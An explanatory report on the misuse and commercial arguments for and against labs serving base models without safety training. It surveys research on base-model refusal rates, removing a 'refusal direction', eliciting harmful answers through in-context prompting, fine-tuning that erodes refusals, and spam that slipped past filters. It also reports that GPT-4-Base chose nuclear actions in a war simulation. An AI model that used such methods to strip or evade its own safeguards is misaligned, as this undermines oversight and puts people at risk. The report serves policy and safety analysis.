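# The misuse and commercial arguments against serving base models without safety training

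## What a base model is and who can use one today

A base model is a language model that has been through only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text. It continues whatever text a person gives it. Developers make assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by putting a base model through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and decline some requests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell these assistants but keep the underlying base models almost entirely in-house. Other developers, such as DeepSeek in China and the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, publish base models that anyone can download. People disagree about whether the closed labs are right to withhold theirs, and much of the disagreement depends on what post-training adds.

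### From predicting text to answering questions

In pretraining, developers run a model over a very large body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the actual next token more probable. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ, training maximises the sum, over every position t, of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). According to *Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate base models, web pages typically supply a large part of the text, and textbooks, academic papers, code and synthetic text make up the rest. DeepSeek pretrained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens. The procedure is the same whether the text is a question, a recipe or a court judgment.

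Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The objective is still next-token prediction, but each example now pairs an instruction with a good response, and special markers separate the two. Preference training follows, using examples that each contain an instruction, a preferred response and a rejected one, and it shifts the model towards the preferred kind. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's responses, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

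The most visible result of post-training is that the model follows instructions, but post-training also gives it a stable character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, an assistant is still completing text. The software lays out the conversation as a dialogue, and the model writes the Assistant's lines. Post-training also teaches the model to refuse some requests, usually of kinds its developer judged harmful, because the developer included refusals among the good responses.

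For the University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026), a group of faculty fellows gave the same prompts to the base and assistant versions of Ministral 3 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral AI. The base model continued "List three causes of World War I." as a page from a homework-help website, with a username, an ID number and a date in 2013, then a heading for the answers and the username of the supposed respondent. The reproduced output contains no causes of the war. The base model continued other prompts as a textbook or a quiz sheet, or repeated variations on the same question in a loop. The assistant treated the prompts as requests and answered them, with the headings, bold type and numbered lists familiar from commercial chatbots.

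The base model's output was a reasonable prediction, because sentences like that one often appear at the top of homework pages on the web. A user who wants the causes has to write text that the causes would naturally follow. Opening with "The three main causes of the First World War were" may be enough. The user can also put several solved questions before the new one, which is how developers usually test base models. With five solved examples in front of each question, DeepSeek's largest base model scores 90.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. So a base model has much of the knowledge before post-training starts, but it doesn't reliably provide it when asked directly.

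A base model continues harmful text the same way. If a text opens like instructions for something dangerous, the model continues it as such texts usually continue, as far as its training data covered the subject. Pretraining includes no step that teaches the model to refuse. The model may also drift into a news report or a forum argument, because those follow such openings too.

### Terms that are easy to confuse

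People sometimes use "uncensored model" both for a base model and for an assistant whose refusals someone has removed, by further training or by editing its parameters. The altered assistant still treats a prompt as a request and answers it in an orderly way. A base model has not been trained to refuse requests or to answer them, so the altered assistant is probably more convenient for a person with a harmful purpose and little skill at writing prompts.

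Both base models and assistants can be supplied through hosted access or as open weights. With hosted access, the model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can log, filter and cut off use. With open weights, the developer releases the model's parameters for download and cannot monitor or withdraw the model afterwards. DeepSeek supplies V4 both ways. Its terms of service govern the hosted version (DeepSeek, 2026), whereas anyone who downloads the weights only has to comply with the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. *Kimi K3*, from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, is an assistant with open weights. OpenAI's *davinci-002* is a base model with hosted access, though OpenAI now marks it as deprecated.

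"Safety training" is the part of post-training that teaches refusals and related behaviour. It is one of several safeguards. Before pretraining, a developer can filter the data to remove personal information, as DeepSeek does, or dangerous technical material. During use, a provider can monitor accounts for suspicious patterns and run separate filters on prompts and outputs.

Moonshot AI's notes on its own benchmark tests show these layers at work. One benchmark had 80 coding tasks, some related to cybersecurity. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one task but triggered 13 "fallbacks", in which Anthropic's system apparently passes the work to another model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had ten refusals, which Moonshot AI attributes to a "cyber guard". At least for Fable 5, then, most of the interventions were not refusals by the model itself.

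A company that hosted a base model would give up trained refusals but could keep its monitoring and filters. An open-weight base model keeps only the protection gained by filtering its training data, because whoever runs it decides whether to add other safeguards.

### How the line between base and assistant became blurred

In many recent models, pretraining and post-training are not as cleanly separated as described above. Most frontier models now go through midtraining, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as any phase between pretraining and post-training. Midtraining data often includes code, mathematics and text formatted as instructions and responses. Developers generally count midtraining as part of making the base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the Allen Institute's report on its open models, describes a base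 model trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining and then 100 billion in midtraining. The institute deliberately included instruction data and examples of step-by-step reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for post-training.

The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi reports in *K2-Horizon* (2026) that its pretraining data included about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, and that its midtraining data included records of AI agents at work, already in the chat format of the finished assistant. In *The Base Model is Dead* (2026), Varun Singh, who leads pretraining at the American company Arcee AI, notes that the pretraining mix for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had whole categories of question-and-answer and conversational examples. He concludes that the names of the training stages have become less informative.

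*It's All Training* (2026) shows that a model can come out of pretraining already behaving in part like an assistant. It compares three models of 600 million parameters that differ only in their pretraining data. Two learned from ordinary text, one from Wikipedia and the other from educational PDFs, and could not produce valid answers to multiple-choice questions until they had gone through post-training. The third learned from synthetic text that included instruction-following. It could answer the questions without post-training, and it scored 16 to 17 points higher than the other two did after post-training. These models are tiny by current standards, so the size of the gap may not carry over to large ones.

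Some models are exceptions. Singh describes Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 as trained without synthetic data and on web text filtered to remove the output of other language models. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* says that "most 'base' releases have some instruction data baked in." For researchers who want a base model in the older sense, Arcee published TrueBase, an early checkpoint of its Trinity Large model trained on 10 trillion tokens with no instruction data.

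The word "base" refers to a stage in a developer's production process and only loosely indicates how a model will behave. A base model that learned from many chat transcripts will be easier to get answers from than an older one. It may also occasionally refuse a request, since refusals are common in such transcripts. Claims about what base models do, on either side of the dispute, therefore depend on the particular model.

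### Who offers base models in late 2026

The most important base model open to the public is DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek released it under the MIT licence on April 24, 2026, along with a smaller base model and the assistant versions of both. It stores each parameter in about one byte, so it takes up about 1.6 terabytes. That is far too much for a home computer, but a company or university can run it on a large rented server. Small base models need much less hardware, and the New Mexico fellows ran theirs on a consumer graphics card.

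Not every developer of open weights follows this practice. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in late July 2026. Leung (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* that the model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open-weight model in the world. But the announcement page, Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026), listed a single planned download, and the model card describes only the assistant. This was a change from the company's earlier model, which it had published in a base version (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K2 Base*).

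DeepSeek evidently had a base version of its next release, V4.1-Flash, but seems not to have published it. The model card, reprinted in AMAImedia's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-FP8-GGUF*, gives test scores for the base version but no download. vLLM's guide to running the model, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, lists two checkpoints, both of them assistants.

| Developer | Model | Parameters | Release | Base version for download |
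|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | April 2026 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash | 284 billion | April 2026 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | September 2026 | None listed |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | July 2026 | None listed |
| K2 Team | K2-Horizon (six models) | 0.9 to 375 billion | November 2026 | Yes, with checkpoints from every stage |
| Arcee AI | Trinity Large | 400 billion | Early 2026 | Yes, including TrueBase |
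| Allen Institute for AI | Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | Late 2025 | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Ministral 3 8B | 8 billion | December 2025 | Yes |

The table is not complete. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) also lists base models such as the Swiss Apertus 70B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B-Base. Still, the pattern is fairly clear. Small and mid-sized base models are plentiful, a few large ones exist, and the two most prominent Chinese developers of open weights each released a major model in the second half of 2026 without its base model.

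In arguments about access, marginal risk means the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with other available tools, which now include every base model in the table. Vetted access is limited to applicants whose identity and purpose the provider has checked, and it usually comes with conditions. For example, OpenAI has let some researchers use GPT-4-base.

The misuse argument for withholding base models is that a model without reliable refusals would help with harmful requests that an assistant would decline. The commercial argument is that few customers want a base model, while serving one costs money and puts the company's reputation at risk. Those who favour access reply that strong base models can already be downloaded, so offering another adds little risk, and that vetted access could serve researchers at less risk than general release.

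## The misuse argument: models that do not reliably refuse

The misuse argument is that a base model learns from harmful text as well as useful text but has not had the post-training that teaches refusals, so a company that served one would be giving harmful help to anyone who asked. This conclusion assumes that the model has learned something dangerous, that it complies with harmful requests in practice, that its answers are good enough to use, and that the company's other safeguards fail.

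The claim about pretraining has good support. Rathi and Radford write in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) that large-scale pretraining gives models capabilities almost indiscriminately, and that post-training brings them out in a form people can use. The claim about post-training is slightly out of date. According to OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), the company trained o3 to refuse, but trained GPT-5 Thinking with a newer method that focuses on whether the answer itself is safe. So a base model lacks training both in refusing and in answering a borderline question while leaving out the dangerous part.

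### How often base models refuse

Some base models refuse harmful requests, although many researchers used to assume that models learn to refuse only in post-training. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested three small base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. Each model was given 100 harmful instructions, laid out as dialogues between a user and an assistant, and had to write the assistant's reply. On average the base models refused 48% of the instructions, while their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless instructions, so the base models were distinguishing between the two kinds of request.

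Earlier work on chat models had identified a "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal activity that separates harmful instructions from harmless ones. When the team added this pattern to the base models' activity, the models refused over 88% of harmful requests. When the team removed it from Qwen and Gemma, the refusals almost disappeared. In those two models, post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had already produced. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, and removing the pattern did not stop them.

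The percentages are rough. The team counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry", which misses refusals worded differently. They also warn that small changes to a prompt can greatly change what a base model does. For example, in a follow-up test reported in the comments, Pythia 12B, an older base model with public training data, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only the labels "User" and "Assistant". When the prompt also introduced the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, the model refused all of them, often by claiming that it didn't understand or couldn't help.

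Chatbot text in the training data may explain some of the refusals. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came out after ChatGPT and may have been trained on its answers or other synthetic text. This can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA 1 was trained on web pages collected before ChatGPT's release and still refused about half of the harmful requests.

Newer base models differ even more from one another. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) tested base models on 200 harmful requests. A Qwen base model refused 97.5% of them, a LLaMA base model 47.5% and a Ministral base model 29.5%.

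Base models can refuse requests, but a company could not rely on their refusals. The refusals come from the character called "Assistant" in the text, and the user, who writes that text, can replace the character with another. Post-training makes the assistant character much harder to replace.

### Whether clumsiness protects

Base models are bad at following instructions, but they can still be useful to a malicious person. In *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that people could prompt open base models to give harmful answers that a GPT-4 grader rated about as risky as those of models fine-tuned for malicious purposes.

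The malicious models in the comparison began as ordinary open-weight chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. After they were altered, they were no safer than the base models. A developer that publishes its chat model's weights therefore gains little protection by withholding the base model.

Trained refusals can be fragile even when nobody is trying to remove them. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took models that had learned to refuse and trained them further on school mathematics problems. The rate of harmful answers nearly quadrupled for models with ordinary pretraining.

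With hosted access, by contrast, users cannot change the model's parameters unless the provider sells fine-tuning, so they have to get past an assistant's refusals by prompting alone. A hosted assistant therefore offers protection that a base model lacks. This makes the misuse argument stronger against hosting a base model alongside a closed assistant than against publishing one alongside an open assistant.

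### Erratic behaviour in a role

A separate worry is that base models are unpredictable. The best-known evidence comes from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024), which simulated eight fictional nations, all run by the same language model, dealing with one another for 14 turns. On each turn, a nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks and trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. The simulation began in a neutral setting, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. The team ran each of these three scenarios ten times with each of four post-trained models and GPT-4-Base.

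| Model | Nuclear actions, neutral | Nuclear actions, invasion | Nuclear actions, cyberattack | Average escalation score, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.21% | 0.13% | 0.17% | 20.9 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.20% | 0.18% | 0.14% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.08% | 7.09% | 6.71% | 19.1 |

About 7% of GPT-4-Base's actions were nuclear, while GPT-4 took no nuclear actions. GPT-4-Base's reasons could be flippant, as when it justified one nuclear attack by noting that many countries have nuclear weapons and adding, "We have it! Let's use it."

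The escalation score in the last column weights each action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. GPT-3.5, a post-trained model, was about as escalatory as the base model on this score. It took roughly twice as many actions, most of them milder. Post-training made the most extreme choices rare, but it did not make every model peaceful.

I would not read the 7% as a preference for war. Choosing at random from 27 actions would select each one 3.7% of the time, so GPT-4-Base may have been fairly indifferent between the options. Rivera and colleagues describe the model as unpredictable and unrepresentative of the models that companies deploy. Their simulation is good evidence against letting a base model act on its own, but not evidence about whether one would help a malicious user, because no user in the simulation asked for anything harmful.

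### Filtering what the model learns

Data filtering, one of the safeguards other than refusal, works directly on base models because it is meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes such a filter. When OpenAI trained these two open-weight assistants, it removed harmful material from the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, reusing filters from GPT-4o. Because this filtering came before post-training, when the models were taught to refuse, it also affects any base model underneath, including the approximate one that an outside researcher reconstructed from gpt-oss.

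OpenAI then tested what an attacker could get out of the larger model. It trained a copy to comply with harmful requests and browse the web, and also trained it on specialist biology data. The altered model was strong on written questions about biological threats but weaker at fixing complex laboratory procedures. OpenAI concluded that the model stayed below the "High" capability level in the company's risk framework. The model evidently still knew something about the subject despite the filter, at least once it could browse the web. The test doesn't show how much of its remaining weakness was due to filtering.

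*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled comparison of several 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about hazardous biology. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A gentler version had a small classifier review some of the flagged documents and used less than 1% as much computation as training. The models had no formal instruction training, so the results apply fairly directly to base models.

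The filtered models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology and about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They stayed that way when the team trained them on 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, holding out more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards. The team admits that 300 million tokens is not much and that a determined attacker could pay for more computing. They expect the supply of good data to limit attackers more, since the relatively harmless set they used, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make.

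Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better on larger models. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and compared removing individual tokens with removing whole documents. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, reaching the same performance on medical text took about 7,000 times as much computation with token filtering as with unfiltered data, compared with only about 30 times as much with document filtering. Their models are very small compared with frontier models, so the trend may not hold at that scale.

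Developers of biology models already depend on data filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. The same paper describes a related technique that confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of a model during training. The developer can then remove that part for general release and keep the full version for trusted users.

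Filtering has limits. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still answer questions about hazardous biology when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. A model can also work out harmful facts from harmless ones. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using tiny models and an invented set of drugs. They removed every statement that named a drug as a way to cause a given injury, but kept ordinary information on side effects. The models learned to refuse direct requests, yet still gave the harmful answer in 31% of cases under one attack and in 43% after harmless further training. Removing the side-effect information as well brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%.

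### Teaching safe behaviour during pretraining

A developer can also put examples of good behaviour into the pretraining data. Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful web pages so that they explained the danger, turned the worst ones into dialogues in which an assistant refuses, and added educational text on why such things are wrong. They also marked harmful passages with a special tag. When they gave the resulting base model the openings of harmful texts, it completed them 11% of the time, compared with 44% for a base model with ordinary pretraining.

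Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested when to introduce this material. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, using only safe text until they added the material, which they did at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. With ordinary text generation, the base models were safest when the material was added after 20% or 60% of training, and least safe when they were trained only on safe text.

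The ranking changed when the team used the harmfulness tag to steer the output, and including the material from the start worked best. The steering software follows several continuations at once and drops those after which the model predicts that the tag is likely to come next. A company hosting a base model could build this steering into its service, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out.

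Training only on safe text gave the worst result here, although filtering worked well for biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so removing them removes the knowledge. Being rude or going along with a bad request takes no special knowledge, and a model may need to have seen such behaviour to avoid it. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far. Sam and colleagues measured broad categories of harm and note that biological weapons and cybersecurity would probably need additional work.

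### Monitoring and filters on a hosted model

A company that hosts a base model still has its monitoring and filters, which work whether or not the model refuses. *Safety best practices*, from OpenAI, recommends that businesses building on OpenAI's models send a scrambled identifier for each user. The identifiers are optional, but they let OpenAI trace abuse to one person without disrupting service for the whole business.

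The GPT-3 models that OpenAI first offered to developers in 2020 were base models, so it has some experience with their misuse. It reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most". According to ITPro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available*, when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to everyone, it partly credited stricter content filters and training in following instructions for limiting abuse. Base models by definition lack that training. GPT-3 also contained far less knowledge than current models, so its record is only weak evidence that hosting a frontier base model would be safe.

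Monitoring works best against large, repetitive abuse, but even then it can be slow. OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* describes a spam program called AkiraBot that wrote its messages with GPT-4o mini. The spam went unnoticed for four months, until the security firm SentinelOne reported it and OpenAI closed the account. GPT-4o mini is trained to refuse harmful requests, but this did not stop the spam because a single advertising message looks harmless and only the volume reveals the abuse.

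For rare but very serious harms, closing an account comes too late because the user already has the answer, so the output filter has to catch the answer the first time. Rathi and Radford point out that people have found cheap ways around even frontier companies' filters. Filters may also work less well on base models. A request to an assistant usually shows what the user wants, but a base-model prompt may be half a page of a novel or a laboratory manual, whose purpose is harder to judge. A strict filter would then block many writers and researchers who have good reasons to want a base model.

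### Willingness and capability

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating a model's willingness to go along with a harmful request with its capability, meaning how useful its help is to the person asking. The refusal rates from Kissane and colleagues and the completion rates for the models with safety material in their pretraining both measure willingness. Biology filters reduce capability. OpenAI tried to measure gpt-oss's capability separately by first training away its refusals.

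The more a model knows and can do, the more its missing refusals matter. A frontier base model that refuses half the time could be much more dangerous than a small one that complies with everything, because a user can retry a refused request, while the small model may offer nothing beyond an ordinary web search.

A base model can also lack skills that an assistant learns in post-training. OpenAI taught gpt-oss to reason through problems and use tools at that stage, and a base model without such training will be worse at long tasks such as breaking into a computer network. The gap is narrowing as developers move this training material into earlier stages, as the K2 Team did with its records of AI agents at work. The most informative safety test for a base model would therefore measure what a skilled user can accomplish with it while the provider's filters are on. The provider would still have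 to work out the marginal risk.

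## The commercial argument: demand, reputation and cost

A company that considered a base model safe to host might still not offer it because of weak demand, the risk to its reputation or the cost of servers. OpenAI has cited declining usage and limited computing capacity when retiring its base models. The claims that closed labs are protecting their reputations and want to keep base models away from competitors are mostly inferences from past incidents.

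### How OpenAI withdrew its base models

In June 2020 OpenAI opened its Completions API, which let developers send any text and get back a continuation. Base models suited this well, and OpenAI offered four: ada, babbage, curie and davinci. In March 2023 it added a chat interface, in which developers send a list of messages and keep the instructions separate. OpenAI reported that by July 2023 the chat interface accounted for 97% of its API GPT usage.

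OpenAI then announced that it would focus on chat and had no plans to release new public models on the old interface. It said that structured prompts often gave better results and reduced the risk of prompt injection, in which a model treats outside text as the developer's instructions. It also wanted to make better use of its computing capacity. It did not cite misuse by customers as a reason.

OpenAI scheduled two newer base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, to replace its original four in January 2024. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, it told developers in September 2025 that it would shut both down on September 28, 2026, along with two post-trained GPT-3.5 models. It described these four as older models with declining usage. By November 2026, OpenAI no longer listed the two base models among those awaiting shutdown, so it has evidently removed them from its standard service. OpenAI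 says developers can "in some cases" arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model through its sales team, but doesn't specify which models qualify.

### Whether low demand was a cause or a result

The 97% figure is good evidence that developers preferred chat in 2023. Base models made up at most 3% of usage, and probably less, because the old interface also served models trained to follow instructions. But those developers were choosing between new assistants and base models from the GPT-3 generation. OpenAI didn't sell access to the base version of GPT-4 and let only some researchers use it.

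Over time, customers had less reason to choose the base model davinci-002. Its training data ended in September 2021. OpenAI charged $2 per million tokens for it, while GPT-4o mini, a much more capable assistant, cost $0.15 per million input tokens. On the model's page, OpenAI advised most customers to use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 instead. Declining use of an old and relatively expensive model is weak evidence about how many people would pay for a current base model.

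OpenAI has also been closing down one business use of base models, fine-tuning on a customer's own data. In 2023 it offered davinci-002 for this. In May 2026 it closed its self-service fine-tuning platform to organisations that had not used it before, and in January 2027 existing customers will lose the ability to start training jobs.

Demand for base models was probably small once good assistants existed, and OpenAI's later choices made it smaller, but there was always some. In 2021 a text-adventure game built on GPT-3 attracted more than 20,000 players a day. It also caused one of OpenAI's first public controversies over what a model had written.

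### Who gets the blame for a model's text

Latitude, a start-up in Utah, launched the game AI Dungeon in December 2019. A player typed what a character did or said, and the model wrote what happened next. The game first used an earlier OpenAI model and switched to GPT-3 in July 2020. Latitude had fine-tuned its model, so it was not a raw base model, but it would continue almost anything, and players had fairly free access to it. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI required most customers, but not Latitude, to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content.

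OpenAI said that in April 2021 it discovered, through a new monitoring system, that some players were using the game to generate sexual stories involving children. It asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude hurriedly released a crude filter, and players complained that it flagged the phrase "8-year-old laptop". Latitude also had staff read flagged private stories, which many players considered an invasion of privacy.

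The two companies disagree about who acted first. Latitude writes in *OpenAI and Filters*, its later apology to AI Dungeon players, that it learned of the problem and approached OpenAI, which then gave it very little time to build its own filter or adopt OpenAI's stricter one. Latitude also admits that it banned some players for text that the model had written. It traced some of this text to unsafe material in its own fine-tuning data and removed that material. It then concluded that OpenAI's underlying model had also learned from unsafe data, a problem Latitude could not fix.

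Players mostly blamed Latitude, and Latitude put part of the blame on OpenAI. OpenAI treated the stories as its problem even though another company ran the game. Responsibility is especially hard to assign with a base model because the user and the model both write the same document, and either may introduce the offensive part.

The affair also showed that some people want such models to write text that a large company would rather not be associated with. One player analysed 188,000 adventures exposed by a security flaw and found that 31% contained words suggesting sexual content.

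Meta presented Galactica, a language model for science, on November 15, 2022. It had trained the model on data that included 48 million scientific papers, and advertised that it could summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles. Users of the public demo soon found that it also produced convincing nonsense and some offensive text. Meta was criticised mainly for the model's inaccuracy, and took the demo down on November 17.

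Much of the criticism fell on Meta rather than on the people who had written the prompts. MIT Technology Review accused the company of hubris, in a passage reprinted in Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president of AI research, said in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that Meta had withdrawn the demo so that it would not mislead people. She thought the public had expected a product when Meta was offering research. The model itself remained available to researchers, according to a team statement quoted in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022).

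Two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also made things up but gained an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. OpenAI had acknowledged this fault in its announcement. Galactica's reception was therefore probably due in large part to Meta's advertising, and a company that modestly described a base model as a research tool might get a better response.

The reaction to Galactica made Meta more cautious. When it released its first Llama models in February 2023, researchers had to fill out a form to get them. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said this was because people had thrown "vitriol at our face" over Galactica. Those Llama models were base models, so LeCun was directly citing reputation as a reason to restrict access to base models, though Meta still released them.

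### Memorised books and songs

A base model also exposes its provider to more legal risk, because it reproduces memorised text more readily than an assistant does. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published as both a base model and an assistant. They calculated how much of a book each version could reproduce over many attempts, counting only runs of at least five matching words. The base model reproduced up to 92% of a book, in passages of up to 2,680 words. The assistant reproduced between 10.5% and 24.5%, close to the level the team would expect without memorisation.

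When the team fine-tuned the assistant on novels by Haruki Murakami, it could again reproduce between 49.7% and 80.3% of books by other authors. Post-training had made the model less likely to reproduce the books but had not removed them from its parameters. An outside researcher has also recovered book passages from the base model reconstructed from gpt-oss. The risk varies widely by book and by model. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that two Llama models with 70 billion parameters had memorised most of several books, but that most models had memorised little of some other books.

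This matters in American courts because of fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. In cases against Anthropic and Meta, judges accepted that training on books could be fair use. Liu and colleagues, who include a copyright scholar, write that a key factor in these rulings was the lack of evidence that the models reproduced the books. They argue that poor safeguards could weaken a fair use defence.

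OpenAI uses a similar point in its own litigation in New York. *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (PayAuthors, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the court in October that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. A public base model would probably reproduce text verbatim much more often, which would make the statistic much less helpful to its developer. The judge had not yet ruled on fair use in mid-November, when *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that he had accepted 56 briefs from outside parties.

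OpenAI has already lost a case in Germany over nine songs. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the court treated lyrics memorised in the model as copies and held OpenAI liable when a simple prompt reproduced them. The court accepted that responsibility could pass to a user who "provoked" an output, but it is unclear whether OpenAI or the user would be liable if someone typed the first line of a song into a base model and let it continue. The judgment was not final, and Meese expected an appeal.

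None of the leading closed labs has publicly given copyright as a reason for withholding base models, though it is reasonable to infer that it is one. But withholding them removes only part of the copyright risk. If the Munich court is right that memorisation is copying, assistants that have memorised protected text infringe too. A host could also put a copyright filter on a base model, as Google does with Gemini, which often returns an empty response when it starts to recite a book. The filter doesn't catch everything, though. After fine-tuning, Gemini 2.5 Pro still reproduced about 42% of *Sapiens*, a popular history book, in passages of more than 50 words.

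### What it costs to keep a base model running

A base model and the assistant made from it have different parameters, so a provider that serves both has to keep two models loaded. To generate each token, the hardware has to read the model's parameters from memory. Providers make this affordable by handling many requests together, so that one read serves them all. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) says that "utilization sets the real cost." Requests for the base model can't be grouped with requests for the assistant, so if there are few of them, the base model's servers sit mostly idle.

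If a base model fits on eight GPUs, the processors that run such models, and each costs $3 an hour, running it for a year costs about $210,000 (8 × $3 × 8,760 hours). At davinci-002's price of $2 per million tokens, the company would have to sell about 105 billion tokens a year to recover this, or about 3,300 every second. At $15 per million, it would have to sell about 14 billion a year. This rough estimate leaves out staff and spare capacity, and the largest models need more than eight GPUs.

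An amount like this is small for a leading lab, and the number of models matters more. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), which explains why it retires old assistants, Anthropic wrote that the cost and complexity of keeping models available "scales roughly linearly with the number of models we serve". A base model would be one more model to serve, although Anthropic was not discussing base models.

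A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* asked how this fitted with OpenAI's offering roughly a hundred models. OpenAI has since been cutting that number, and scheduled more than a dozen models, including GPT-4, for shutdown on a single day in October 2026. Its withdrawal of base models was therefore part of a much wider reduction.

Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it announced that paying users of its website could keep using the model and that others could request API access, which it intended to grant liberally. A lab can evidently afford to keep a little-used model running when it sees a good reason to.

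*Economics of Claude 3 Opus Inference*, an outside estimate by a researcher called Antra, assumes that Opus 3 has about a trillion parameters and runs on groups of 32 GPUs, each group costing Anthropic about $25,000 a month. By this estimate, Anthropic would break even with a group only 7% busy if it could start and stop the group instantly.

In practice a group may take minutes to start, and researchers tend to want it at the same times, for example before conference deadlines. Antra simulated users with habits like its own and found that, when their activity was correlated, 25 of them were enough to cause hour-long outages on one group a couple of times a week. Antra also counts as a cost the profit Anthropic would lose by not using the hardware for a busier model, which it estimates at $120,000 to $170,000 per group. These figures depend on guesses about Anthropic's hardware and software,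 so the reasoning is more useful than the amounts.

Antra proposes charging researchers the normal price but limiting each to about five requests a minute. That would suit people exploring a model by hand and prevent sudden peaks. Large automated experiments would still need a separate arrangement.

The same approach could work for a base model. If 50 research groups shared the eight GPUs in the calculation above, each would pay about $4,200 a year, plus a share of the lab's lost profit. Cost is therefore a poor reason to refuse customers who would pay the full price, though it is a good reason not to offer a base model cheaply to everyone.

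### Keeping base models from rivals

Another suggested motive for withholding base models is competition. A base model can be a better starting point than an assistant for a company building its own product, because it has no established character to train away. No leading lab has publicly given this as its reason.

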